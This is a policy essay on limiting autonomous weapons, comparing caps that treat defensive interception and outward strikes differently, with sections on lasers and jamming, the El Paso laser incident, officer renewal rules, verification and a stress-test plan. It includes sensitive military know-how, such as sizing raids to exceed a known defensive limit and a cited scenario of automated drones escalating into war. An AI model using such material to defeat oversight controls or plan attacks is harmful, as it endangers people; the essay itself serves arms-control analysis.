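| Target | Autonomous fire? | Reason or condition |
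|---|---|---|
| Drone or missile approaching a nuclear-linked site | Yes, outside the cap | The defending weapons stay within a fixed boundary |
| Long-range missile predicted to land in the protected area | Yes, outside the cap | The type of warhead makes no difference |
| Missile whose engines are still burning | No | It may be a satellite launch or headed elsewhere |
| Crewed bomber or command aircraft | No | It may be part of the rival's nuclear force |
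| Satellite | No | It may provide early warning of a nuclear strike |
| Early-warning radar, bomber base, missile launcher or submarine | No | The owner may fear losing its ability to retaliate |

The risk of nuclear escalation is another reason for the aircraft rule. Acton and colleagues warn that the United States might mistake a nuclear-armed Russian bomber that was in the air only for its own safety for one on a conventional mission, and shoot it down. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, adds that future long-range interceptors could threaten the aircraft leaders would use to command nuclear forces.

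Satellites need a separate provision because some missile defenses can destroy them. Careless wording about "objects in space" could include a satellite passing overhead, even though it isn't a weapon heading toward the defender.

An officer could still order a strike on these targets after a briefing on any nuclear role they may have. The rule could also give countries a reason to shelter their conventional missiles by mixing them with nuclear ones. Acton and colleagues suspect that China may already see such entanglement as a way to deter attacks. Requiring human approval limits this protection because it slows an attack without ruling it out.

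Limiting where interceptors are fired from can reduce the risk they pose. A military could place long-range interceptors where their usual flight paths don't point at a nuclear power, and require human approval for any shot toward one. There is a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which confined interceptors to agreed areas and required new early-warning radars to be at the edge of a country, facing outward. But a location that reassures a neighbor may be a poor one for stopping missiles. If moving a battery would leave a city exposed, better communication with the neighbor is probably wiser.

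Existing notification rules help only a little. The United States and Russia still follow a 1988 agreement to announce tests of long-range missiles, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. The wider Hague Code of Conduct has 145 member states but sets no clear deadline for notice. In July 2026, the United States complained that China had given only hours' warning of a submarine missile test, as Frontado (2026) reports in *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*.

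The following month, 41 states asked for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article, dismissed the request as an attempt to control China's nuclear forces.

A government can't give 24 hours' notice before firing an interceptor at an incoming missile, but it could announce the locations of its long-range interceptors in peacetime and give a day's notice of tests. In a real attack, the launch system could automatically send other nuclear powers the same launch data that neighbors would receive about stray interceptors. The message should go directly to radar crews, because Norway's notice of a 1995 rocket launch failed to reach the Russian crews.

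A rival won't simply believe a message that a launched rocket is an interceptor, because an attacker could say the same of a nuclear missile. But the rival's radar crews can check the message against the rocket's path, so the message would give them a reason to wait. Sending it could also help an enemy find the launchers, so only large fixed sites, whose locations rivals already know, should do so.

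Washington and Moscow once tried to set up a joint center for sharing launch data. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mitigating Miscalculation* attributes the failure of that center and of a broader notification system to disputes over missile defense and trust. Automatic messages about interceptors would face the same disputes, but they would require less of the governments involved. The Shenzhen dialogue, if it happens, would be a natural place to propose them.

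## Using jamming, lasers and microwaves before missiles

The surest way to keep an interceptor from alarming a rival's radar crews is not to launch one. Jammers, lasers and microwave weapons can stop some drones without launching anything, and they usually do less damage beyond the target than a missile does. They are obvious candidates for a freer exemption, and the Pentagon's directive already spares non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment its senior review. (A drafter should name the permitted weapons instead of copying the word "non-kinetic", because sources disagree about whether it covers a laser that burns through a wing.)

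### How each one works

A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses for its control link or satellite navigation. A drone that loses its operator may hover, land, fly home or carry on, depending on its programming. One that loses satellite navigation tends to drift off course. The noise affects every receiver within range on the same frequency, including friendly ones.

A laser heats one spot on one target until something fails, then turns to the next. It needs a clear line of sight, and cloud, fog, rain and dust all weaken the beam. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how long the beam must stay on a drone. If it must stay for five seconds, and turning to the next drone takes two more, a laser with a range of 10 kilometers could stop about 34 ordinary drones in the four minutes they need to cross that distance. Against jet drones flying at 450 kilometers an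 hour, the same laser could stop only 11.

High-power microwaves disrupt or burn out a drone's electronics. The beam is wide, so one burst can disable several drones at once. But the beam spreads as it travels, so a target twice as far away receives a quarter of the intensity.

Jamming and today's tactical microwave weapons do not stop ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile near its target is falling, and its warhead keeps falling even if its electronics are ruined. The missile usually has no control link to jam and can navigate by measuring its own movements, though jamming may make it less accurate if it also uses satellite navigation. A microwave weapon with a range of one kilometer would have less than a second to act on the missile.

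Lasers may eventually do better. Aviation Week's *Rafael Sees Lasers Downing Ballistic Missiles, Eyes Golden Dome* reports that the chairman of Rafael, the Israeli company that makes the Iron Beam laser, expects it to intercept ballistic missiles "in the coming years". Some of the timelines in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* are five to ten years or longer. For now, these weapons are least useful against the missiles that make the strongest case for an exemption.

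### Combat, trials and company claims

Israel's lasers have the clearest combat record. They shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in fall 2024, The Jerusalem Post reports. Israel's Defense Ministry declared Iron Beam operational in September 2025, and the army received its first system that December. But in August 2026, a senior defense official said the army still had only one system and that it wasn't operational (Zomer, 2026, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*).

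The military had said in March that it wasn't using Iron Beam "regularly" against Iranian attacks, which suggests some use, so the two statements aren't quite consistent. Either way, the laser played little part in the war. The air force later said it would need 14 batteries to make a significant difference. *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that Israel tested Iron Beam with its Iron Dome missiles in mid-2026. The Jerusalem Post's sources expected closer integration by the end of the year.

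Britain is further behind. In November 2025 it ordered DragonFire lasers for its navy under a $414 million contract, with the first due in 2027 (Ruitenberg, 2025, *UK Royal Navy to equip MBDA’s drone-frying lasers by 2027*). Last month it cut the order from four lasers to two and delayed them until at least 2028, according to British newspaper reports relayed by InternetUA (2026, *Британія вдвічі скоротила замовлення на лазерні системи DragonFire*).

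A Ukrainian-made laser may also have shot down a harder target, a Russian jet drone, for the first time. INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense* describes a report of the shootdown, which was based on a Ukrainian presidential adviser's account. One success doesn't show how well the laser would work against 50 jet drones in a night.

The evidence for microwaves comes mostly from trials. *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, an article from DE&S, the defense ministry's procurement agency, says British soldiers disabled more than 100 drones with a demonstrator, including two swarms in a single engagement. Army Technology reported this as a single swarm of up to 100 drones, but the agency's figure is a total for all the trials. A sergeant who operated the weapon said it would be a great asset "with improvements on range and power".

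The American company Epirus says its Leonidas microwave weapon disabled all 61 drones in an August 2025 demonstration, 49 of them with one pulse (Epirus, 2025). It is unclear whether the 49 flew as one formation, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Epirus Leonidas destroys 49 drones in largest swarm test at Camp Atterbury*. The US Army has also taken microwave weapons to an exercise in the Philippines (Sandall, 2025, *US Army, Philippine Air Force test counter-drone systems at Balikatan 2025*). There seems to be no well-documented case of a microwave weapon stopping an armed drone in combat.

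| Weapon | Best evidence | Range | Claimed cost per shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Beam (laser) | Combat use of related lasers in 2024, little use in 2026 | Up to about 10 km | A few shekels |
| DragonFire (laser) | Trials | No reliable figure | Under £10 |
| British demonstrator (microwave) | Trials | Up to 1 km | Under 10p of energy |
| Leonidas (microwave) | Company demonstration | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |

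The British microwave figures come from DE&S's *British Army test radiofrequency weapon on drones for the first time*. Costs per shot are probably the most misleading numbers in the table because they exclude the weapon's price. If the original DragonFire contract covered four lasers, each cost about $104 million. An Iron Dome interceptor costs about $50,000, so each laser would have to replace roughly 2,000 interceptors to pay for itself. The contract may include development work that later lasers won't need, but a laser is still expensive if cloud prevents its use.

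Weather also affects how low the cap can safely be, because an attacker can wait for a cloudy night, when lasers work poorly. If a government sets a low limit on missile launches because it has lasers, it may have only missiles to use during the largest raid.

### Do they escalate less?

Jamming, lasers and microwaves avoid the risk that an interceptor missile will miss and fly on into another country, as one did at Przewodów. They don't eliminate debris, because a drone burned by a laser still falls, sometimes with its warhead intact. A laser beam that misses can also blind a pilot or dazzle a satellite's sensor.

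Jamming is also partly reversible. It stops when the operator switches off the transmitter, and the drone may survive. *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (Watson, 2026) reports that American forces on the border use jamming to send some drones back where they came from. The owner of a drone that turns out to be harmless loses little, but the owner of a hostile one can send it again, which is why the commander there prefers to have a laser as well.

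But jamming can send a drone into a neighboring state, as may have happened in Poland in September 2025. A drone that loses satellite navigation 300 kilometers from a border and flies on 10 degrees off course will reach the border about 50 kilometers from its intended crossing point, possibly over a country outside the war. A long-range drone may also have enough fuel to fly much farther than a stray interceptor.

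Defenders near a border should therefore prefer to bring a drone down where it is. If they have only jammers, they should at least send the neighbor the drone's last known position and heading.

Jamming and similar tools can also endanger airliners by disrupting the radar, communications and GPS of passing aircraft (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). Satellite navigation signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can drown them out. An airliner at 11 kilometers has a direct line of sight to transmitters more than 400 kilometers away. Most are too weak or point the wrong way to affect it at that distance, but a powerful one could interfere with flights in several countries. Other air defenders would also find it harder to recognize an airliner that reports a false position, and could shoot it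 down far from the jammer.

The most serious objection is that, between nuclear-armed rivals, a jammer meant for drones might also interfere with an early-warning radar or a command link. Officers who lose contact with a missile base wouldn't know that the link will return when the jammer is switched off, and they would also expect to lose contact at the start of an attack. There seems to be no public case of a crisis that began this way, but a cap shouldn't treat jamming as harmless just because it causes no physical damage.

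Lasers and short-range microwaves probably carry less risk of escalation than missiles, as long as the airspace is clear. Jamming probably does too if it is done deep inside a country and on narrow frequencies, but it is doubtful that powerful navigation jamming near a border is less risky than missiles.

Counting shots would also be a poor way to limit some of these weapons. A microwave pulse that disables 49 drones counts as 49 engagements but arguably only one launch, and a jammer can run all night without launching anything. Drafters could exempt both weapons from the numerical cap and instead limit their power, direction, frequencies and hours of use. The permitted frequencies should exclude any that a nuclear power uses for early warning or command.

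### Party balloons over El Paso

A weapon with no explosive warhead can still close an airport, as happened in the United States in February 2026. The month before, Defense Secretary Hegseth had approved lending a 20-kilowatt laser called LOCUST to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the US border. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, which cites the Wall Street Journal for the loan, says CBP was to use the laser at Fort Bliss, an Army base next to El Paso's airport in Texas.

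The Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civil airspace, had planned to discuss the laser on February 20, DW reports. CBP fired it on February 9 without coordinating with the FAA. The operators shot at metallic party balloons that they had mistaken for drug cartel drones.

Late on February 10, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace within 11 miles of the airport. It classified the area as "National Defense Airspace" and warned that pilots who entered could be intercepted (KVIA, 2026). The closure stranded some travelers (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*). It also surprised air traffic controllers and the airport's managers, according to Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. The FAA reopened the airspace a few hours later.

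Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that the government had dealt with "a cartel drone incursion". SOFX (2026) reports his statement along with a CNN source's claim that the laser had shot down four balloons, but OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) says the firing hit nothing. The balloon accounts rely on unnamed officials, so the number of hits is uncertain, but later reporting has not supported Duffy's version.

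On February 26, the military used a laser to bring down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles away. The FAA closed a smaller area this time, and commercial flights continued. The agency had not approved either use of the laser, according to a New York Times report cited by Flying.

None of these accounts suggests that the laser chose its own targets. People made both mistakes, though the low cost of each shot may have made the mistakes easier, since a crew would be very unlikely to fire a scarce Patriot missile at a party balloon. Software that can fire a laser for almost nothing may also fire at many more things that nobody has properly identified.

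The FAA and the Pentagon tested the laser together in New Mexico in March (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). By late August the military was using a laser in the Rio Grande Valley, this time with regular FAA coordination. It brought down 11 drones in ten days. Officials told Watson that the number of drones probing that part of the border had fallen by about 75 percent, but two weeks is too short to know whether the smugglers gave up or moved.

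### The November agreement

On November 9, 2026, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed an agreement on testing and using counter-drone weapons in the United States. The FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems and recommend ways to reduce the risks. It has already assessed the Pentagon's laser, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

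The agencies did not publish the text, so its strength is unknown. According to the official summary quoted by Vincent, if the FAA wants more protection it can take its own measures, "including restricting airspace", as it did in El Paso. The summary mentions no FAA power to stop a laser from firing.

A stricter cap could bar automatic use of jammers, lasers and microwaves in peacetime until the aviation authority, such as the FAA, has approved the weapon, the place and the hours. The approval should cover a set period, because operators can't call the authority about each drone. In a war zone with closed airspace, most of these restrictions would be unnecessary.

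### Drones without radio links

An attacker can defeat a jammer by using drones that don't need the signals it blocks. Some drones receive commands through a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Others navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps, or find targets without an operator. Drones that transmit little or nothing are also harder to detect, according to a brochure from the arms company BAE Systems quoted in The Cipher Brief.

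Suppose jamming stops 80 percent of drones that rely on radio signals and none of the rest. If 10 drones out of 100 navigate by themselves, jamming stops 72. If 60 do, it stops 32, and the defenders have to shoot at 40 more. Jamming may account for a large share of the drones that Ukraine reports stopping, so a cap on launches based on raids there could become too low if more drones navigated by themselves, even if the total number of drones stayed the same.

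Microwaves still work on many of these drones because they disrupt the electronics directly, as CBS News explains in its report on the British trial. But with a range of one kilometer, the crew has only 24 seconds against an ordinary drone and 8 against a fast jet. Shielding a drone's electronics could shorten that range.

### Which weapon to try first

A crew can afford to try a less destructive weapon first if

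time to impact > time to try it and check the result + time the backup weapon needs

If jamming and checking take 60 seconds and a gun or interceptor needs another 30, the incoming weapon must be at least 90 seconds away when jamming starts. That is about 4 kilometers for an ordinary drone and 11 for a jet drone. A missile flying at 300 meters a second would have to be 27 kilometers away, but a ship's radar may not detect it until it is 15 kilometers away.

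| Threat | Try first | Then | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drone deep inside the country | Jamming | Laser, interceptor drone or gun | No jamming that reaches air routes |
| Ordinary drone near a border or airport | Laser, if the airspace is clear | Interceptor drone or gun | No navigation jamming |
| Drone without radio links | Laser or interceptor drone | Microwaves, then guns | Don't wait for jamming to work |
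| Swarm close to the site | Microwaves | Guns and lasers | Keep friendly electronics out of the beam |
| Jet drone | Laser, if it has time | Fast interceptor or missile | Prepare the backup at once |
| Cruise or anti-ship missile | Interceptor missile | Gun | Jam its sensors at the same time, not beforehand |
| Ballistic missile | Interceptor missile | Another interceptor | No delay for jamming, lasers or microwaves |

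Expensive missiles remain the last resort against every drone in the table. Using them last also saves interceptors for the ballistic missiles that nothing else can stop.

Using jamming, lasers and microwaves before missiles should be a default rather than a legal condition for firing. A crew may have a broken jammer, fog over the base or 30 drones arriving together, and a rule that required it to try these methods first could get people killed. The crew should be free to skip a step, but the weapon should record the weather, the equipment's status and the time left so that an auditor can later check whether the reason was real.

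## Choosing and testing a cap that treats attack and defense differently

Several people have proposed limits on automated escalation, but the best-known proposals give no numbers, and most leave the treatment of defensive fire open.

The closest thing to a cap in an official American document is a suggestion in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The commission suggested that the United States, Russia and China agree to build in "automated escalation tripwires" that would "prevent the automated escalation of conflict in specific scenarios without human intervention". The only scenario it named was the use of nuclear weapons, and it didn't address whether shooting down a missile could count as escalation.

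*AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reports that the idea came from arms control experts who met the commission's representatives in November 2020. They wanted tripwires to "disallow escalatory moves without human approval". Most people wouldn't call an interception an escalatory move, but a drafter shouldn't leave that to interpretation.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* deals with defense more directly. It proposes treaties that would require a circuit breaker in every military AI system. The breaker would monitor an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons on all sides would pause or scale back "offensive military actions" while their sensors kept running. Defenders might still be able to respond in proportion.

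This is nearly an asymmetric cap, but the center doesn't define "offensive", so a strike on a launcher could count as offensive or defensive. An attacker's raid could also raise the metric enough to pause the victim's counterattack. The center concedes that aggressors might gain and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats, but it accepts those risks to keep a skirmish from growing into a war.

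Scharre is more doubtful. He told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no good way to call a timeout in a war and doesn't know how a "speed limit on warfare" would work in practice. Rodriguez, who hosted the interview, nevertheless calls circuit breakers "vital" in her summary of it. In Foreign Affairs, Scharre proposed limiting autonomous weapons by geography, time and target instead. He treats automated missile defense as an established special case, noting that at least 30 countries have defensive systems with human-supervised autonomous modes.

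### Four designs and the same raid

We can use the 40-missile example to compare four ways of writing a cap. To fire two interceptors at each missile, the defense needs 80 launches in two minutes. Its four operators can together approve 16 launches a minute.

A single cap of ten autonomous launches a minute for both attack and defense leaves the defense 52 launches. Between 2.9 and 14.3 missiles get through, depending on whether the crew spreads its shots or fires in pairs. The same cap is far too loose for attack, because the computer could use all 20 of its launches against enemy launchers, and then between 11 and 24 missiles would get through.

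A cap high enough to cover the raid would also allow too many attacks. It would have to permit 24 autonomous launches a minute, and at that rate software could strike 1,440 launchers in an hour.

A cap on outward action only, such as ten strikes an hour, removes this conflict. The defense makes all 80 launches, and about 0.4 missiles get through. But the rule doesn't interrupt defensive fire or require anyone to watch it, so software that mistook returning jets for missiles could fire at all of them.

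A drafter could also set separate allowances, such as 10 outward strikes an hour and 30 defensive launches a minute. With the operators' approvals, the defense could make 46 launches a minute, more than the 40 it needs. If the operators were too busy to approve anything, the defense would have 60 launches in total, and between 2.2 and 10.3 missiles would get through. This design requires someone to predict the largest raid.

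The fourth design caps outward action and exempts interception only while certain conditions hold. One condition is that an officer renews the exemption after every 60 launches.

| Design | Launches at missiles | Expected leakers | Autonomous strikes on launchers allowed in two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cap of ten launches a minute | 52 | 2.9–14.3 | 20, at the defense's expense |
| Outward cap of ten an hour | 80 | 0.4 | 10 |
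| Outward cap plus 30 defensive launches a minute | 80 | 0.4 | 10 |
| The same, with no approvals | 60 | 2.2–10.3 | 10 |
| Outward cap plus conditional exemption, renewed on time | 80 | 0.4 | 10 |
| The same, but nobody renews and fire stops | 60 | 2.2–10.3 | 10 |

In every row but the first, a drafter could cut the last column to zero without changing the number of leakers. The main advantage of treating attack and defense separately is therefore that negotiators can argue about the outward number without putting a ship's crew at risk.

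The conditional design looks like the best of the four because it sets no ceiling on defensive fire but still requires someone to check it during a raid. It is also the most complicated, and the last row shows what can happen if the check goes badly.

### The conditional exemption in full

| Condition | Possible wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Uncrewed weapons in flight whose predicted path ends inside the defended zone | Automatic fire at crewed aircraft |
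| Zone | A mapped area around a named site or ship, excluding other countries unless they consent | "Local" defense that spreads across a region |
| Halt | A trained operator is on watch and can stop new launches within five seconds | A battery firing while its crew is in a shelter |
| Launchers | The exemption never covers fire at launchers, radars, vehicles or people | Counterattacks under a defensive label |
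| Renewal | An officer renews the exemption after 60 launches or 30 minutes, whichever comes first | A mistaken defense that nobody questions |
| Record | The weapon saves the track, the settings and the reason for each shot | Explanations that officials invent later |

The clause uses the term "uncrewed weapons" because "materiel" would include fighter jets. The five-second limit on halting also matters because, at 40 launches a minute, about three more interceptors would launch in that time. That is already a lot if a friendly pilot is asking for the cease-fire.

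NSCAI's recommendations partly support the renewal rule. The commission recommended that, where feasible, missions include points at which a human has to review a system's status and authorize its next actions. It wanted more frequent reviews in changeable places such as cities than underwater or in space. The number 60 therefore needn't apply everywhere. A battery beside an airport might need renewal after 20 launches, and a ship alone in the ocean after 100.

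The commission rejected a requirement for human approval at every step of an engagement, warning that it could push commanders toward less precise, unguided weapons. A renewal rule avoids this problem because the crew makes one decision for dozens of shots.

Counting launches also does less harm under a renewal rule than under a cap. If damaged radars force a crew to fire many interceptors at each missile, a cap would soon make the crew stop firing. Under a renewal rule, an officer would only have to decide whether to continue, and would do so when the defense clearly isn't working as intended.

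Software or hardware could enforce some of these conditions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an officer approves limits on area, time and target class before a mission. A chip in the weapon then checks each action against those limits, even without a radio link, and keeps a record. The worked example is a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone, and the paper leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. The design could be borrowed for an air defense battery, but the paper doesn't show that such a chip would work there.

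### When the renewal comes due

At 40 launches a minute, the defense reaches its sixtieth launch after 90 seconds, with 20 still to make. If the officer takes ten seconds to answer, about seven launches have to wait. The delay does no harm if those interceptors can still reach their targets.

If they can't, the harm depends on how the crew fires. If the crew fires in pairs, three missiles would face no interceptor and a fourth would face only one, which raises the expected number of missiles that get through from 0.4 to 3.5. If the seven lost shots were all second shots, the number would rise only to 1.0.

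The system can avoid the pause by asking early:

launch at which to ask = renewal limit − (launches per second × seconds the officer needs)

An officer who needs 30 seconds to decide should get the request at the fortieth launch, a minute into the raid. The defense keeps firing during those 30 seconds.

Thirty seconds isn't long enough to review 40 engagements, so the screen should show only a few facts that could reveal a mistake. Examples are how many targets failed to answer a friend-or-foe challenge, whether any friendly aircraft are overdue, and whether anyone has called for a cease-fire. If the screen doesn't show such facts, the officer will probably learn to press "renew" without thinking.

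The harder problem is what the weapon should do if the officer doesn't answer. The officer may be dead, cut off or busy. If the weapon stops firing, the last 20 launches never happen, and a crew that had been firing in pairs would let through about 10.3 missiles instead of 0.4. If the weapon keeps firing, it may go on making a terrible mistake.

The formula for holding fire at a possible airliner, p < d ÷ (d + N), gives a rough answer. Stopping would result in about ten extra leakers. If each one kills one person and the mistake would be shooting down two friendly two-person jets, continuing saves lives on average unless the chance of a mistake is above 71 percent. For an airliner with 176 people aboard, the threshold falls to about 5 percent.

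The default should therefore depend on the target. If no answer comes, the weapon should keep firing at ballistic missiles that are falling toward the zone, since no ordinary aircraft flies like that. It should stop firing at anything that might have people aboard, unless authorities have confirmed that the airspace is empty. All autonomous outward action should also stop.

Blycha and colleagues prefer a stricter default, under which a weapon that loses its link also loses its authority once it reaches the limits its commander set. That makes sense for a drone looking for targets, because it can go home, but a ship with missiles 50 seconds away can't.

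### Protection for an attacker

Exempting defense from the cap can protect an aggressor. A government might order a first strike, expect 40 missiles in return, and calculate that its interceptors will stop nearly all of them. Under a single cap, with the crew firing interceptors in pairs, it would expect about 14 hits, which might deter it.

The objection that the exemption protects aggressors is partly right, for the same reasons that missile defense can weaken deterrence. But aggressors already have this protection without the exemption, because air defenses have no numerical cap now. Taking it away would also hurt the victims of aggression, who need interceptors at least as much. And a cap on autonomous weapons wouldn't stop a government that had decided to start a war, because it doesn't restrict strikes that people order.

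A drafter can still keep the exemption from directly supporting an attack. Suppose a few armed drones escort bombers into enemy airspace and automatically shoot down surface-to-air missiles fired at the bombers. Each shot is literally an interception, but its purpose is to help the bombers reach their targets. The exemption would not cover these shots if the defended zone excluded other countries unless they consented. The bomber crews would lose some protection, though a person could still order the escorts to fire.

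A tougher proposal would suspend the exemption for any state that breaks its outward cap. This would leave sailors undefended because of someone else's decision, and no government would obey the rule during a raid.

### Limits that a rival can't see

A cap in software is very hard to verify. NSCAI judged in 2021 that compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons couldn't be checked, because foreign inspectors would need access at short notice to the weapons' code. States would be unlikely to allow that, since it would expose their weapons' weaknesses. Even if inspectors confirmed the limit, an engineer might be able to change it the next day.

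The commission suggested research on weapons that keep records outsiders can authenticate. Inspectors could then spot-check the records if they suspected cheating. For example, a state could publish a digital fingerprint of each record soon after the shot and hold back the record itself. If a rival later challenged the shot, the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered the record since. It wouldn't show that the original records were accurate or complete, although the rival's own radars might have detected launches missing from them.

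Outside observers can also consider the speed of an attack, though speed alone is weak evidence of a violation. If 40 launchers leave their bases and missiles hit all of them within a minute, an officer probably didn't consider each one. But 40 equally fast hits on fixed tunnel entrances could come from a plan that people approved months ago.

An asymmetric cap reduces this problem by making cheating less valuable. Under a single cap, an honest country might let 14 missiles through while a cheater defended itself fully. If both sides exempt interception, the honest country keeps its whole defense, and the cheater mainly saves the half minute or so that an officer would need to approve a strike on a launcher. That is a real advantage if a drone is already overhead, but it is much less harmful to the honest country than letting 14 missiles through.

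NSCAI also argued that promises can help without verification. It wanted nuclear powers to pledge that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, reasoning that countries build risky systems partly because they fear that others are doing so. This argument is weaker for launcher strikes because many governments would like to destroy launchers faster, while few want a computer to start a nuclear war.

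Sharing technology may be more promising. The commission notes that in the 1970s the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent people from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. The commission wasn't sure that AI has an equivalent, meaning something that makes accidents less likely without making the other side's weapons much better. A device that counts outward launches and blocks the eleventh would be fairly close to an equivalent.

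### Raids sized to the cap

An enemy that knows a defensive limit can send one more missile than the limit can handle. If a crew can make 30 autonomous launches and 16 human-approved launches a minute, it can fire two interceptors at each of 46 missiles in two minutes. Against 80 missiles, it would let through an average of about 6.9, even if it spread its interceptors across all of them. Without the limit, and with 160 interceptors ready, it would let through an average of 0.8.

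This is the main reason to prefer renewal to a fixed defensive allowance. An enemy could still try to exploit renewal by sending drones until the defense had made about 55 launches, then timing a missile salvo to arrive as the officer got the request. The enemy would gain very little from this if the request comes early and the defense keeps firing at ballistic missiles by default. A commander could also vary the renewal number from night to night.

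A government should therefore publish its outward cap, because the cap is meant to reassure rivals, and keep its renewal settings secret. Secrecy makes verification harder, but a rival has much less reason to worry about how often an officer checks on a defense that can't shoot at its territory.

### Rules that trigger each other

When two sides' drones follow fixed rules, one side's response can trigger the other's. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments program their red lines into fleets of drones. One side crosses a line, the other side's drones attack automatically, that attack crosses a deeper line, and the exchange grows into a world war. The scenario is fictional and doesn't show how likely such a war is, but it does show that the dangerous part of the rule is answering a violation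 with a counterattack.

An exemption limited to interception mostly avoids this, but it can fail when two hostile ships are close enough for their defended zones to overlap. Suppose Ship A fires two interceptors at a stray drone. They miss and continue into Ship B's zone, where B's software correctly identifies them as incoming uncrewed weapons and fires two interceptors at each. Some of those fly toward A, and A responds in the same way. If every interceptor missed and flew on toward the other ship, the number fired would double each round, for a total of 126 after six rounds.

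That is a worst case, and nothing like it seems to have happened. Most interceptors would hit something, destroy themselves or fall into the sea, and many defenses would struggle to engage an interceptor. But it could happen without either side deliberately firing at the other. In this example, the renewal rule would interrupt B during the sixth round, but keeping the zones apart would be much better.

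Even a successful interception can make a crisis harder to manage. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre imagined automated missile defenses shooting something down during a standoff like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the public outcry making it harder for leaders to back down. His example involved dead service members, so the rule against automatic fire at crewed aircraft removes much of the danger, but a government may also feel humiliated by losing an expensive drone.

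### What a state can adopt alone

A state can adopt most of the conditional design on its own. It can limit its outward action, exempt its interceptions, require renewals, keep records and run tests. It gives up little by going first, since officers can still order any lawful strike and its defensive systems can keep firing. In the United States, the overdue revision of the Pentagon's directive would be an obvious place to start.

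Limiting its own weapons first wouldn't let one side prevent every flash war, because the other side's software could still escalate by itself. But a chain of automatic counterattacks needs two participants, so a person on the side with the limits would at least have to make the next move.

Other measures need a partner:

- Neighbors have to consent to intercepts over their territory and agree on how to report stray interceptors.
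- Rivals have to agree on how far apart to keep automatic defenses at sea.
- Inspections of firing records require both sides to open some of their files.
- A circuit breaker that pauses every side at once requires a treaty, a shared way of measuring escalation, and trust that the other side's weapons have really stopped.

The second item could fit into an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, which Scharre and NSCAI both propose. They would model it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Scharre credits the 1972 agreement with reducing unplanned incidents between the two navies. CNAS (2024), the think tank where he works, has also called for rules and confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems.

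Verifying compliance is the hardest part. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. But inspectors can take samples from a chemical plant, while a country could install a software circuit breaker for an inspection and delete it afterward.

### A test plan

Before adopting a cap, a government should test how it would work in a severe raid. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* recommends stress-testing military AI in simulated combat, especially in unfamiliar environments, and continuing to monitor it after deployment. The numbers below are starting points that a government should adjust to its own defenses.

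| Test | Setup | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large raid | The worst five minutes on record, then twice as many weapons, starting at an unannounced hour of a long watch | The cap adds fewer than 0.5 expected leakers |
| Misidentified aircraft | Friendly jets with broken identification equipment and airliners taking off during a raid | No automatic shot at a crewed aircraft, and a halt order works within five seconds |
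| Border | Stray drones, interceptors that miss, and a neighbor that withdraws consent during the raid | No automatic shot that could land in a country that hasn't consented, and the neighbor gets the track within a minute |
| Lost communications | Testers cut the link to headquarters, then the operator's console | Fire at ballistic missiles continues, fire at aircraft-like targets and all outward fire stop, and the record survives |
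| Relabeling | A team tries to strike a launcher under the exemption by editing target lists, enlarging the zone or moving the ship | No strike escapes the outward cap, and every attempt appears in the record |
| Chain reaction | Two copies of the system face each other, with a stray drone between them | The firing dies out without human help |

The first condition is deliberately strict. A ten-second pause that prevented the defense from taking seven second shots would add about 0.6 leakers and fail the condition. The government would then have to make the renewal request appear earlier.

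The test should use real crews, not simulated ones that always answer in ten seconds. The crews should also face some renewal requests they ought to refuse, because otherwise a crew that approves every request would get a perfect score.

If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials of the aircraft test, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. A system that makes no mistakes in 100 trials could still wrongly shoot at almost one aircraft in 33. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, which is feasible only in simulation. The result would then apply only to situations like the ones they simulated.

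That is a serious limitation because, as Scharre points out, nobody knows in peacetime what an enemy will do. Systems also tend to perform worse in war than in tests. The team that plays the enemy should therefore be free to invent its own tactics, and its members should get credit for every failure they cause. They shouldn't work for the unit that wants the exemption.

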